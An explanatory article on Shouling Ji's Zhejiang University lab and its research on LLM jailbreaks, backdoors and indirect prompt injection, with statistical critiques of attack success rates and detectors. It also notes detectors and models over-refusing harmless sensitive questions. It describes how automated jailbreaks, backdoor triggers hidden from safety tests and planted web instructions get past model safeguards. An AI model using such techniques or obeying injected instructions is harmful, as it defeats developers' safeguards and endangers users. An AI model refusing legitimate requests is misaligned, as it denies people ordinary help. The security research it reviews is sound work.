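# Shouling Ji's research on jailbreaks and safety defenses for large language models

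## Shouling Ji's lab and how model safety is tested

Shouling Ji is a computer security researcher at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, and director of its Network System Security and Privacy (NESA) lab. Since 2025, the lab has published several papers on how well AI models resist misuse and how to improve their resistance. The models include chatbots, systems that read images, image and video generators, and agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out a task in several steps.

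Ji is a Qiushi Distinguished Professor in the university's College of Computer Science and Technology and has an adjunct research post at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His official NESA Lab biography lists two doctorates, in electrical and computer engineering from Georgia Tech and in computer science from Georgia State University. The computer science bibliography dblp dates the Georgia Tech degree to 2016.

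### From software bugs to language models

NESA Lab's home page lists four research areas: data-driven security, AI and security, software and system security, and big-data analysis. Language models are not a separate area, and the lab came to them from older subjects. Around 2015, Ji worked largely on de-anonymization, which means recovering people's identities from network data after someone has removed the names. By 2019, two other lines of work were well under way, and the lab's list of selected papers includes a good example of each. MOpt, at the USENIX Security conference, improved fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one breaks it. TextBugger, at the NDSS security conference, changed a few characters or words in a text so that people still understood it but a text classifier misclassified it.

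Research on jailbreaks borrows from both fuzzing and earlier attacks on trained models, such as TextBugger. An automated tool that attacks a chatbot generates inputs, records the responses and keeps the variants that worked best, much as a fuzzer does. NESA Lab's *News* announcements show the lab's move toward language models, with a paper on backdoors in pre-trained language models in September 2021, one on making large language models more robust in November 2023, and an award in August 2024 for AdversaFlow, a visual tool that tests language models by attacking them.

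Ji's research is the work of a fairly large group, and Ji rarely leads the recent papers. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work and the last usually heads the group. Ji comes last on fifteen of the seventeen papers in the table below, and an outside index of machine-learning papers, ML Anthology's *Ji, Shouling*, gives the same author order for those at the ICLR conference. The lead authors are students and colleagues. The lab congratulates them by name in its news items, including three who had defended their theses in March 2024. Naen Xu leads four of the seventeen papers and Hengyu An three. Chunyi Zhou and Tianyu Du each appear on ten, and Qingming Li, Changjiang Li and Jiahao Chen are on several. Ting Wang, of Stony Brook University in New York, has written with Ji since at least 2018.

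### Where an attack gets in

Suppose a library runs a chatbot for readers of detective novels, and the chatbot has one rule: never give away the culprit.

A reader's question first goes through an input filter. This is a safety filter, a check separate from the model that blocks prohibited content, and here it blocks any question that openly asks who did it. Other questions go on to the language model, which the developer has put through safety alignment, training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. The model should therefore decline to spoil the ending even when the filter has missed something. A second safety filter then scans the answer and blocks it if it names the culprit. Real systems may lack some of these layers. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to agents, notes that WebGPT, an early web-browsing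 agent built on GPT-3, cleaned neither its inputs nor its outputs.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. It comes in the reader's own message. For example, the reader might ask for a quiz about the novel, and the model gives the culprit's name as the answer to question three. If the library has all three layers, the jailbreak has to get past each of them.

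An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, by secretly changing the model so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Suppose someone tampered with the model before the library downloaded it, so that the word "marmalade" anywhere in a question makes it reveal the culprit's name. The library could test its chatbot for weeks and find nothing wrong unless a tester happened to type "marmalade".

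In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent takes in, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. For example, a reader asks a chatbot whether a novel is worth borrowing, and the chatbot opens a page of reviews where somebody has planted a line telling chatbots to reveal the ending. An input filter that checks only the reader's question would miss that line. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models*, trace the weakness to the fact that such models receive both instructions and data as text, which lets an attacker blur the boundary between the two.

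Images offer another way to jailbreak a model. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a user could submit a photo of a page with a forbidden question on it, and a filter for typed words would miss it.

How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. The reader has black-box access and can only query the model. Someone with white-box access can also see its weights and internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Jiang and colleagues describe how white-box attackers calculate which changes to an input will have the most effect, while black-box attackers have to search by trial and error. Black-box attackers can partly make up for this by developing an input on a model whose internals they can see, then trying it on the target. Access limits defenders too. For example, a library that rents its chatbot from a company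 cannot run a detector that needs the model's activations.

### Counting successes

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. The result is usually a single percentage, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a test that a judge counts as successful jailbreaks. If testers make 200 attempts on the library's chatbot and the judge counts 50 successes, the rate is 50/200, or 25%.

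The same chatbot can get very different scores, partly because testers differ in what they count as an attempt. Suppose each question has a 25% chance of working each time a tester asks it. If testers allow ten independent tries and count a question as a success when any try works, the success rate rises from 25% to 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

The judge matters as well. People can read a few hundred answers, but for thousands most researchers use a judge model, a language model that decides whether a response was harmful or a refusal. It makes mistakes in both directions. Let *p* be the real success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and *f* the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. The test then reports

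*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

With *t* at 90% and *f* at 10%, a real rate of 25% is measured as 30%, which is tolerable, but a real rate of 2% is measured as 11.6%, nearly six times the real value. An imperfect judge therefore distorts the scores of the safest models most.

Judges can also differ on what counts as success. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in a paper on backdoors, note that a model may open with "Sure" and then go back to refusing a few words later. A judge that checks only the opening counts this as a jailbreak, while one that reads the whole response does not. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, a 2025 preprint led by Songze Li and co-authored by Ji, tested the robustness of judge models.

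Test results also depend on which questions are used. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *StealthGraph*, observe that public test sets consist mainly of openly harmful requests, which current defenses often catch, and that requests phrased indirectly through specialist knowledge are harder to detect. Suppose a model complies with 5% of the open requests and 60% of the indirect ones. A test with 80 open requests and 20 indirect ones would give an overall rate of 16%. With 20 open and 80 indirect, the rate for the same model would be 49%. Reporting only the strongest attacks can also change the result. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some jailbreak prompts worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 99% of the time. Those were the strongest of 666 prompts the researchers had gathered from public sites.

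A success rate can be meaningfully compared with another from the same test, with the same questions, judge and number of tries, but comparing percentages across papers is usually a mistake.

A detector should be judged on both its true positive rate, the share of attacks it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. The false positive rate deserves more attention than it usually gets. If one question in a thousand is an attack, a filter with a 1% false positive rate blocks about ten harmless questions for each attack, even if it catches every attack.

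### Risks of AI systems and agents

The surveys that Ji co-wrote come closest to a stated position on all this, though the views belong to every author: nine people for the survey by Jiang and colleagues, which appeared in a Chinese journal, and thirteen for the one by Gan and colleagues. (Ji is also one of more than two dozen authors of a broader survey of AI security and privacy, published in *Science China Information Sciences* in 2025.)

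Jiang and colleagues distinguish security threats, which make a model unreliable or unavailable, from safety threats, which harm the people and things around it. Users may receive abusive or misleading text, companies may face legal trouble because their model wrote malicious code, and attackers may harm the environment by making a model waste energy. They think larger and more robust models have made the older security attacks harder to carry out, while safety threats have grown with the spread of chatbots that follow instructions. They cite two explanations from earlier research for why jailbreaks work. One is that models are trained to be both capable and safe, and an attacker can exploit conflicts between these aims. The other is that safety training may not carry over to some kinds of input that the model can otherwise handle.

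They also treat jailbreaks and prompt injection as much the same in practice. That is reasonable for a plain chatbot but seems less so for an agent, where the two attacks come from different people. In the library example, the jailbreaker is a reader whom the library can block, while the prompt injector wrote a web page and may never have used the chatbot.

Gan and colleagues survey threats to agents built on language models. Earlier surveys sorted threats by the component they attack or the stage at which they occur. Gan and colleagues argue that many threats span several components or stages, so they sort by source instead: a bad input, a flaw in the model, or a combination of the two, such as a backdoor and its trigger. They also separate security and safety problems from privacy and ethical ones. They list six features that distinguish agents from older AI systems: control by a language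 model, inputs and outputs in several media, inputs from several sources, many rounds of work, memory, and tool use. In the research they reviewed, goal hijacking (their term for turning a model away from its assigned task, which includes prompt injection) was linked to all six features, and jailbreaking to all but memory.

Web access also makes an agent safer in some ways. In their analysis of WebGPT, access to search results reduces made-up answers and makes the underlying model harder to copy, because an attacker sees summaries of web pages instead of the model's own knowledge. But any page the agent opens could contain malicious instructions, and anyone collecting private information gains a capable tool for finding it. They conclude that browsing lowers the risks that come from flaws in the model and raises those that come from inputs. They reasoned about one old system and did not test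 attacks on it, and a current agent with better filters might have different risks, though browsing the open web should increase the risks from inputs for any agent.

The survey is fairly critical of existing defenses. It describes protection against hijacking through images as insufficient, and defenses outside the model as often suited only to particular attacks. It recommends checking for backdoors at every stage, covering inputs, training data, tool calls, memory and outputs. It also describes detecting a hijacked model from its internal activations as promising but in need of systematic testing. Some of the lab's later work pursues these ideas. Yuyou Gan, the survey's first author, later led work on a jailbreak detector for vision-language models that relies on particular neurons, and Hengyu An led work on a defense that restricts which tools an agent can call.

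### The main papers

The table follows NESA Lab's full publication list as of May 2026, with titles cut at the colon. ICLR, ICML and AAAI are conferences on machine learning and AI, ACL and EMNLP are on language processing, and USENIX Security and NDSS are on computer security. TIFS is a journal, *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics & Security*. "Benchmark" marks papers whose main product is a test.

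| Title | Lead author | Venue and year | Attack or defense | System tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STAR* | Jianing Liu | ICLR 2026 | Attack | Language models |
| *StealthGraph* | Huawei Zheng | ACL 2026 | Attack | Language models |
| *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* | Rui Yin | ACL 2026 | Attack | Language models |
| *CLIBE* | Rui Zeng | NDSS 2025 | Defense | Language models |
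| *FraudShield* | Naen Xu | The Web Conference 2026 | Defense | Language models |
| *From "Sure" to "Sorry"* | Yuyou Gan | ICLR 2026 | Defense | Vision-language models |
| *MADA-Attack* | Zhihan Qin | ICML 2026 | Attack | Vision-language models |
| *Bridging the Copyright Gap* | Naen Xu | AAAI 2026 | Benchmark | Vision-language models |
| *IPIGuard* | Hengyu An | EMNLP 2025 | Defense | Agents |
| *Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools* | Ping He | TIFS 2026 | Attack | Agents |
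| *SOPE* | Ruixiao Lin | ICML 2026 | Attack | Agents |
| *PerMemSafe* | Hengyu An | ACL Findings 2026 | Benchmark and defense | Agents with long-term memory |
| *ACIArena* | Hengyu An | ACL 2026 | Benchmark | Groups of agents |
| *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* | Naen Xu | ICLR 2026 | Benchmark | Groups of agents |
| *TWIST* | Xindi Li | ACL 2025 | Attack | Image generators |
| *Pretender* | Zekun Sun | USENIX Security 2025 | Defense | Image generators |
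| *VideoEraser* | Naen Xu | EMNLP 2025 | Defense | Video generators |

The lab lists *StealthGraph* under the name *RiskAtlas*. Several related preprints from 2025 are in dblp but not on the lab's list. They include *NeuroBreak*, which is about what happens inside a language model during a jailbreak, and *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, which is about harmful audio from text-to-speech models.

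## How well language models' refusals hold up

Automated attacks still often get past language models' safety training. The lab's main evidence comes from *STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a red-teaming tool and tests it on seven models. The tool's best prompts got harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, 89% of the time. The significance of that result depends on the questions, the judge and the choice of prompts.

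STAR varies the strategy behind its test prompts because earlier automated tools tend to reuse the same few strategies. In the library example, ten rewordings of the request for a quiz about the novel all use one strategy, so a developer who trains the chatbot to refuse all ten may have fixed only one weakness.

### STAR's lead over rival tools

Liu and colleagues took questions from a public collection called the DAN set, named after the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks that early ChatGPT users shared. They kept 250 questions with clearly malicious intent, using 150 to develop the tool and 100 to test it. They also used the 313 questions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades how harmful each response is. They ran four rival tools, GPTFuzz, PAIR, RLbreaker and AutoDAN-Turbo, on the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses to the DAN questions, counting an attack as successful only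 when the response fully complied.

The table compares STAR with whichever rival did best on each model. The margins of error are calculated from the published rates.

| Target model | Success rate: STAR | Success rate: best rival | Lead in points, with 95% margin of error | StrongREJECT score: STAR | StrongREJECT score: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77% | 45% | 32 ± 13 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
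| Llama-2-13B | 77% | 40% | 37 ± 13 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 80% | 4 ± 11 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 62% | 55% | 7 ± 14 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86% | 82% | 4 ± 10 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83% | 82% | 1 ± 11 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 89% | 86% | 3 ± 9 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

With only 100 questions, a tool can come out ahead because the set happened to suit it. If two tools have success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions each, the standard error of the gap between them is

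√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*),

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For GPT-4-Turbo the standard error is about 0.054, so the margin is 11 points and the lead is one point. Only the leads on the two Llama 2 models survive.

This calculation is rough. Each question got five prompts, which adds some information, but even if all 500 attempts were independent, the margins of error on Llama-3.1-8B and the three commercial models would be between 4 and 5 points, still larger than the leads. The lead on Gemma would barely exceed its margin. Comparing the tools question by question might narrow the margins further, but Liu and colleagues report only totals.

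They also developed every tool a second time, using Llama-3.1-8B instead of Llama-2-7B as the practice target. STAR's lead on Llama-2-7B shrank to two points, 55% to 53%, and GPTFuzz led slightly on Llama-3.1-8B, 98% to 96%. On GPT-4-Turbo, STAR now led 87% to 70%, too large a gap to be explained by sampling error. Which tool looks better on a given model therefore depends partly on the model its developers practiced on.

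The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is another source of error. It agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 sampled responses, which is good for a judge model, but the 8% disagreement is larger than five of the seven leads. Gemini also judged its own responses when it was the target.

### Why the two measures disagree

STAR's leads are much larger on StrongREJECT. The benchmark has 313 questions scored from 0 to 1, so the sampling error on a lead is unlikely to exceed 0.08, and all seven leads are larger than that.

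The measures differ most for the rival attacks. Against GPT-4-Turbo, GPTFuzz had an 82% success rate on the DAN questions but scored only 0.49 on StrongREJECT, while PAIR had a 31% success rate and scored 0.51. Partial credit could explain why PAIR and STAR did better on StrongREJECT, because a graded benchmark can give points for a half-useful answer that a strict yes-or-no judge rejects. It cannot explain why GPTFuzz did worse, since an answer that fully complies should get a high grade.

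The questions are the more likely cause. The team had developed the tools on other questions from the DAN set, and GPTFuzz's prompts may suit that set but work poorly on a new one. If so, StrongREJECT is the fairer test and STAR's large lead is real. Grading the same responses with both measures would help to settle this, but Liu and colleagues report each measure on a different set of questions.

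### The five best prompts

All these results come from each tool's five most effective prompts or strategies. Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller test without that selection, using 30 questions with 15 randomly chosen prompts each. STAR still had the highest success rate, but it fell to 23% on Llama-2-7B and 34% on GPT-4-Turbo. GPTFuzz fell to 7% on GPT-4-Turbo, from 82% with its five best.

Repeated tries explain only part of these drops. Five independent tries at 7% each would succeed at least once about 30% of the time, so most of GPTFuzz's 82% must come from picking good prompts. At 34% each, five tries would succeed about 87% of the time, so repeated tries alone could account for STAR's 83%. This is a better argument for STAR than its one-point lead over GPTFuzz.

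According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on the statistics of red-teaming, success rates can be compared only if they represent the same concept and measure it validly. "Success with the five best prompts" may not meet the first condition, because a tool that produces more prompts has more chances to produce five good ones. This measure is suitable for assessing the risk from a persistent attacker, who will reuse whatever works, but estimating how often a typical attack prompt succeeds requires the average.

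### Variety and newer models

Liu and colleagues also claim that STAR produces varied attacks. They generated 500 strategies with STAR and 500 with AutoDAN-Turbo, the only rival that also works from explicit strategies. The mean distance in meaning between two strategies was 0.51 for STAR and 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo. The tools differed less in the variety of their finished prompts, with STAR averaging 0.40 and GPTFuzz 0.38. STAR was not the best on some measures of how evenly the prompts were spread.

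More varied strategies barely raised STAR's success rate. On Llama-2-7B, the full version succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 76% for a version whose strategies were much less varied (an average distance of 0.18). Variety should matter more to testers looking for many different weaknesses than to attackers who need only one.

Most of the target models were old when the paper appeared. Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo date from 2023, and newer models have since replaced all seven. In an appendix that adds two later models, STAR succeeded 72% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 68% on DeepSeek-V3.1, with StrongREJECT scores of 0.74 and 0.81. The drop from 89% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72% on Gemini 3 Pro is larger than sampling error, and all four rival methods also did worse on the newer model. Google's refusals apparently became harder to break, though they still failed on most of the questions.

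### Models behind filters

Liu and colleagues go beyond their data when they discuss deployed systems. They note that leading commercial models typically have input filters and output checkers, and take success rates near 90% as a sign that STAR can bypass them. But they did not test any filter or report which filters, if any, were running when they queried the models. Their results are evidence about safety training but do not establish whether STAR can bypass filters.

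In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), which appeared at ACL in July 2026, Xin, Chen and colleagues ran ten jailbreak methods against seven models and checked whether each of six filters would have caught the attempt, either in the prompt or in the response. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a question about how bomb technology has evolved.

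The table gives each filter's true and false positive rates on these plain requests. The last column shows how many attempts each filter missed when PAIR, an alternative to STAR, targeted the open model Mistral-7B.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | PAIR attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 9% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% |
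| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 53% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 8% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 0% |

PAIR succeeded on Mistral-7B 94% of the time without a filter. LlamaGuard missed 9% of PAIR's attempts, so PAIR could have succeeded at most 9% of the time against the model and filter together. Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter could detect nearly every type of attack, and they suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

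That seems right for attacks that researchers tuned against a model alone, but the evidence is weaker for attackers who know about the filter and adapt to it. Methods that disguised the meaning of a request lasted longer against some filters. Xin and colleagues did not test STAR, and some of their published figures conflict. In one case, they report that a filter caught 57% of the prompts but let 50% of the attempts through.

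The effect on ordinary users is harder to judge. PromptGuard flagged everything, including the harmless requests, which makes it useless here. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model that Xin and colleagues used as a filter, was much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per attempt. It also flagged 14% of the harmless requests. Those were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so everyday questions should trigger fewer false alarms.

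A company that runs a chatbot should therefore test the model and its filters together. The attack success rate for the model alone still matters for open models such as Llama, because anyone who downloads one can run it without a filter.

### Whether a successful attack helps defenders

People usually defend research like STAR by saying that developers can fix the weaknesses it finds. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, argue that an attack's high success rate is a poor guide to how much it helps developers make models safer. They ranked ten categories of attack on Llama-3-8B by how often each succeeded against the undefended model, and separately by how much safer the model became when they gave it examples from that category as a defense.

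How often a category of attack succeeded was only weakly related to how useful it was for defending the model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.215, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Role-play attacks never broke the undefended model but were the second most useful for defending it, while the category with the highest success rate ranked seventh in usefulness.

The principle is sound, but the evidence for it is limited. With ten categories, a correlation of 0.215 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, so success and usefulness could still be fairly strongly linked. The comparison also covers only one model and one kind of defense.

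Zhou and colleagues also point out that a second attack may add little to a defense if it exposes the same weakness as the first. If so, the variety of STAR's attacks could be more useful to defenders than its success rate. Liu and colleagues did not use STAR's output to make a model safer, which would have tested this.

The researchers who developed STAR acknowledge that attackers could use it as well as defenders, but argue that developers need to understand advanced attacks to build better defenses. They offer their code for academic research only and are withholding the full set of jailbreak prompts that STAR generated. This keeps a ready-made collection out of circulation, but it protects less than it might seem to, because they submitted the code with the paper and the research-only restriction cannot stop anyone from misusing it. Their ethics statement promises responsible disclosure,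 which in computer security usually includes warning the makers of a vulnerable product, but does not mention contacting the companies whose models they tested.

### Indirect requests in specialist fields

Most public test sets lack harmful requests phrased indirectly through specialist knowledge. For *StealthGraph*, Zheng and colleagues made some by having a language model reword openly harmful requests. Ji is fourth of the paper's six authors. They built sets of 200 requests, 50 each from medicine, finance, law and education, and tested them on six models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. A response counted as serving the harmful purpose if at least two of three judge models agreed that it did.

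| Set of requests | Average success rate across six models |
|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer (public test set) | 5% |
| AdvBench (public test set) | 7% |
| HarmfulQA (public test set) | 24% |
| StealthGraph, openly harmful | 15% |
| StealthGraph, indirect | 62% |
| StealthGraph, indirect and already successful on another model | 85% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 complied with 5% of the openly harmful requests and 51.5% of the indirect ones. Each set had 200 requests, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. The 85% figure is harder to interpret because it covers only requests that had already worked on Llama-3.1-8B. Since Llama-3.1-8B was not one of the six models, the result shows that those requests carry over from one model to another, but they are not a representative sample of what users might ask.

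A bigger doubt is that some of the measured failures may be answers that a sensible expert would also give. A pharmacist and a poisoner might ask in the same words which common medicines are dangerous together, so a model that answers has not clearly failed. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to check that each rewording kept the original request's harmful purpose, but as a request becomes more indirect, more people have an innocent reason to make it.

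Unlike the STAR team, Zheng and colleagues tested whether training on their requests could make a model safer. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that complied with 79% of the indirect requests and trained it further on 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. Compliance fell to 36% when the training requests came from AdvBench, to 14.5% when they were StealthGraph's openly harmful requests, and to 6% when they were the indirect requests that had already succeeded.

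Training on AdvBench, a general-purpose safety dataset, cut the success rate of such requests by more than half, so Zheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that this kind of data is ineffective against them. Their own data also had an advantage, because the training and test requests came from the same process. On HEx-PHI, a test set from other researchers, requests succeeded 16% of the time after training on AdvBench and 24.5% after training on StealthGraph's indirect requests. Every version also lost six or seven points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that does not measure whether a model has started refusing harmless medical or legal questions.

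Developers whose models answer medical or financial questions should test those models on indirect harmful requests from those fields and on innocent questions that look similar. Zheng and colleagues have released their code and data, so other testers can reuse the requests, but so can people who want harmful answers. The benchmark will also become less informative if developers train on it.

### Backdoors in shared models

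The tests so far assume that the behavior a tester sees is the model's normal behavior. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a model shared online can pass standard safety tests and still carry a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests.

As in the library example, testers would find the trigger only by chance. If the trigger were one word picked at random from 50,000, a test whose questions used 5,000 different words would have a one-in-ten chance of including it. Even then, the tester would see one odd failure among thousands of refusals and could easily dismiss it as a random error. An organization that downloads a model therefore also needs to know who made it and check that nobody has altered the file since its developer tested it.

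## Defenses for vision-language models and AI agents

The lab's two main defenses for these systems are JDJN and IPIGuard. JDJN checks a vision-language model's internal activations for signs of a jailbreak. It can catch most new types of attack if its training examples were varied enough, but in a busy service its false alarms would far outnumber the attacks it caught. IPIGuard limits which tools an AI agent can use. It stopped nearly all the prompt injections in a standard test, but it leaves the agent less able to act on what it reads.

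### Finding the neurons behind a jailbreak

In *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a pilot experiment on four open models, including LLaVA and Janus-pro. For each layer of a model, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless inputs using that layer's activations. The classifier flags an input if a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold.

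They used three sets of jailbreaks. FigStep puts the forbidden request into an image as text, like the photographed page in the library example. JAMLLM makes small calculated changes to an image's pixels. JailBreakV is a mixed collection that includes some FigStep attacks. They also used three harmless sets, two of questions about images and one of ordinary text prompts. The team trained each classifier on one set of jailbreaks and one harmless set, then tested it on all six.

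On familiar data, nearly every layer's classifier was close to 100% accurate. But for Janus-pro, no layer's classifier reached 80% on its worst dataset, and the other models showed the same pattern. Gan and colleagues say this happens because most activations in a layer have nothing to do with jailbreaks and no single layer holds all the useful signals.

JDJN therefore starts by narrowing down the activations. The team takes jailbreaks that worked and looks for the few neurons in a layer that, when switched off, make the model refuse. To find them, they learn a mask *m* that minimizes

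*λ*‖*m*‖₁ + *L*(*fᵢ*(*m*, *x*), *s*).

Here *x* is the jailbreak input and *i* is the layer. The mask *m* has one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron in that layer. The model multiplies each neuron's activation by 1 minus its mask value, so 0 leaves the activation unchanged and 1 switches the neuron off. The masked model's output is *fᵢ*(*m*, *x*), and *s* is the target refusal, "Sorry". *L* is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as "Sorry" becomes more likely, from about 4.6 at a 1% probability to 0.7 at 50%. ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, and *λ*, set to 0.1, is the penalty per unit of masking. The first term keeps the mask small, while the second pushes the model toward refusing.

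The team keeps the neurons whose mask values exceed a threshold, less than 2% of the total, and calls them JailNeurons. JDJN collects their activations from layers spread evenly through the model (every fifth layer in LLaVA, every third in Janus-pro) and feeds them to one linear classifier. Classifying a new input takes only a single pass through the model, before the model generates any of its answer.

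Switching off a layer's JailNeurons raised the chance of "Sorry" from almost zero to about 20% on Janus-pro and 25–46% on LLaVA. Switching off five times as many random neurons had almost no effect. The team had selected the JailNeurons for their effect on this chance, so the comparison is only limited evidence for the method. A better test is whether the selection improves detection. When the classifier used every neuron in the same layers of LLaVA, it wrongly flagged 44% of ordinary text prompts, compared with 1.9% for JDJN, and caught fewer JAMLLM attacks.

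### Results on unfamiliar attacks

The table shows how many attacks each detector caught at a false positive rate of at most 5%. Gan and colleagues trained one version of JDJN on JailBreakV and another on FigStep alone. Neither training set included JAMLLM.

| Detector | JAMLLM, LLaVA | JAMLLM, Janus-pro | JailBreakV, LLaVA | JailBreakV, Janus-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDJN, trained on JailBreakV | 94.2% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
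| JDJN, trained on FigStep | 52.4% | 77.6% | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| CIDER | 76.6% | 72.1% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| JailGuard | 71.0% | 71.0% | 67.6% | 57.3% |
| ECSO | 63.2% | 76.3% | 42.1% | 62.4% |
| GradSafe | 53.4% | 45.4% | 86.2% | 84.4% |
| JailDAM | 34.2% | 43.3% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 34.0% | 61.1% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| AdaShield | 21.3% | 35.3% | 67.5% | 77.4% |

JDJN beats every rival here when trained on JailBreakV, but not when trained on FigStep. On LLaVA, four of the seven older detectors caught more JAMLLM attacks than the FigStep-trained version, and two caught more JailBreakV attacks. JDJN's advantage therefore depends heavily on training with varied attacks.

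The researchers also compared thresholds for selecting JailNeurons by their results on all six datasets, including JAMLLM, and adopted the best ones, so JAMLLM was not entirely new to them. On Janus-pro, the share of JAMLLM attacks caught ranged from 45% to 85% across six thresholds, and the headline figure is the 85%. A developer facing a new attack could not tune the threshold this way and should expect a lower rate.

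JDJN processed a FigStep attack in 1.02 seconds on LLaVA and 0.26 seconds on Janus-pro, faster than CIDER (5.42 and 3.02 seconds), ECSO (15.12 and 5.36) and JailGuard (84.27 and 31.25). Without any detector, the models took 12.08 and 4.29 seconds because they wrote a full answer that JDJN would have blocked. JDJN saves this time only on requests it blocks, but it should add little time to the rest because the model has to process the input anyway.

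### False alarms at scale

The 5% limit applies to MM-Vet, the harmless set that JDJN trained on. On harmless data it had not seen, the false alarm rate depends on the version. The JailBreakV version on LLaVA, which caught 94.2% of JAMLLM, flagged none of the 200 questions in MM-Bench, 1.9% of the text prompts and 1–2% of two sets of app screenshots. On Janus-pro, where the catch rate was 85.3%, JDJN flagged 4.4% of text prompts. Gan and colleagues publish no false alarm rates on unseen data for the FigStep version, so it may raise many more false alarms.

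Even a 2% false positive rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a service receives a million requests and 100 are jailbreaks, a detector with a 94% catch rate and a 2% false positive rate will catch 94 jailbreaks and flag about 20,000 harmless requests. Only about one alarm in 214 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,600.

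The harmless test sets are too small to measure a rate that low. Even with no false alarms in 200 questions, the true rate could be up to about 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 false alarms in the example.

A service should therefore use a detector like this to choose which requests to check more closely, not to block requests outright. Xin and colleagues paid about a cent per request to use o3 as a filter. At that price, checking only the flagged requests would cost about $200, compared with $10,000 for all one million requests.

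JDJN's performance also depends on the choice of harmless training data. When Gan and colleagues replaced MM-Vet with MM-Bench, whose questions are all multiple choice, JDJN flagged 35% of text prompts on LLaVA and 87% on MiniGPT-4. They suspect it had learned to recognize the question format.

JDJN also wrongly flagged harmless requests that sound dangerous. On LLaVA it flagged 39% of OR-Bench and 17% of XSTest, two benchmarks of such requests, and it sometimes flagged a plain request for the key events of the Second World War. Gan and colleagues reply that these benchmarks are stress tests and that leading commercial models refuse more than 90% of OR-Bench. Few everyday requests look like this, but JDJN's false alarms add to the model's own refusals and would mostly affect people with a legitimate interest in sensitive subjects, such as history students.

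### Access, model size and informed attackers

JDJN requires white-box access, so the library could not use it on a rented chatbot. The four models all have about seven billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works as well on much larger ones.

The JailNeuron detector may still work after routine model updates. When the team adapted an eight-billion-parameter LLaVA model to an unrelated task, at least 80% of the adapted model's JailNeurons in each layer they examined were also JailNeurons in the original. They did not test the original model's detector on the adapted one.

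They did simulate an attacker who knows how JDJN works and tries to jailbreak the model while keeping the JailNeurons' activations close to normal. JDJN still caught 90.3% of these attacks. They argue that this is because any change to an image large enough to cause a harmful answer also disturbs the activations. This is encouraging, but they tested only one attack design, and they chose the settings that best met the attacker's two goals combined. Choosing the settings that most often escape detection would have made the test harder.

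Other groups also build detectors from activations, but they disagree about what to train them on. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train their detector without jailbreaks. They fit a classifier at each layer on plain safe and unsafe questions to estimate how strongly the model's activations indicate that an input is unsafe. A second network learns the usual pattern of these estimates for safe inputs, and the detector flags any input that departs from this pattern as an attack. This avoids the problem JDJN had when trained only on FigStep.

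Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* that detectors built only on harmless data tend to mistake unfamiliar inputs for malicious ones. Their method measures whether an input's activations are closer to those of known harmless or known malicious inputs.

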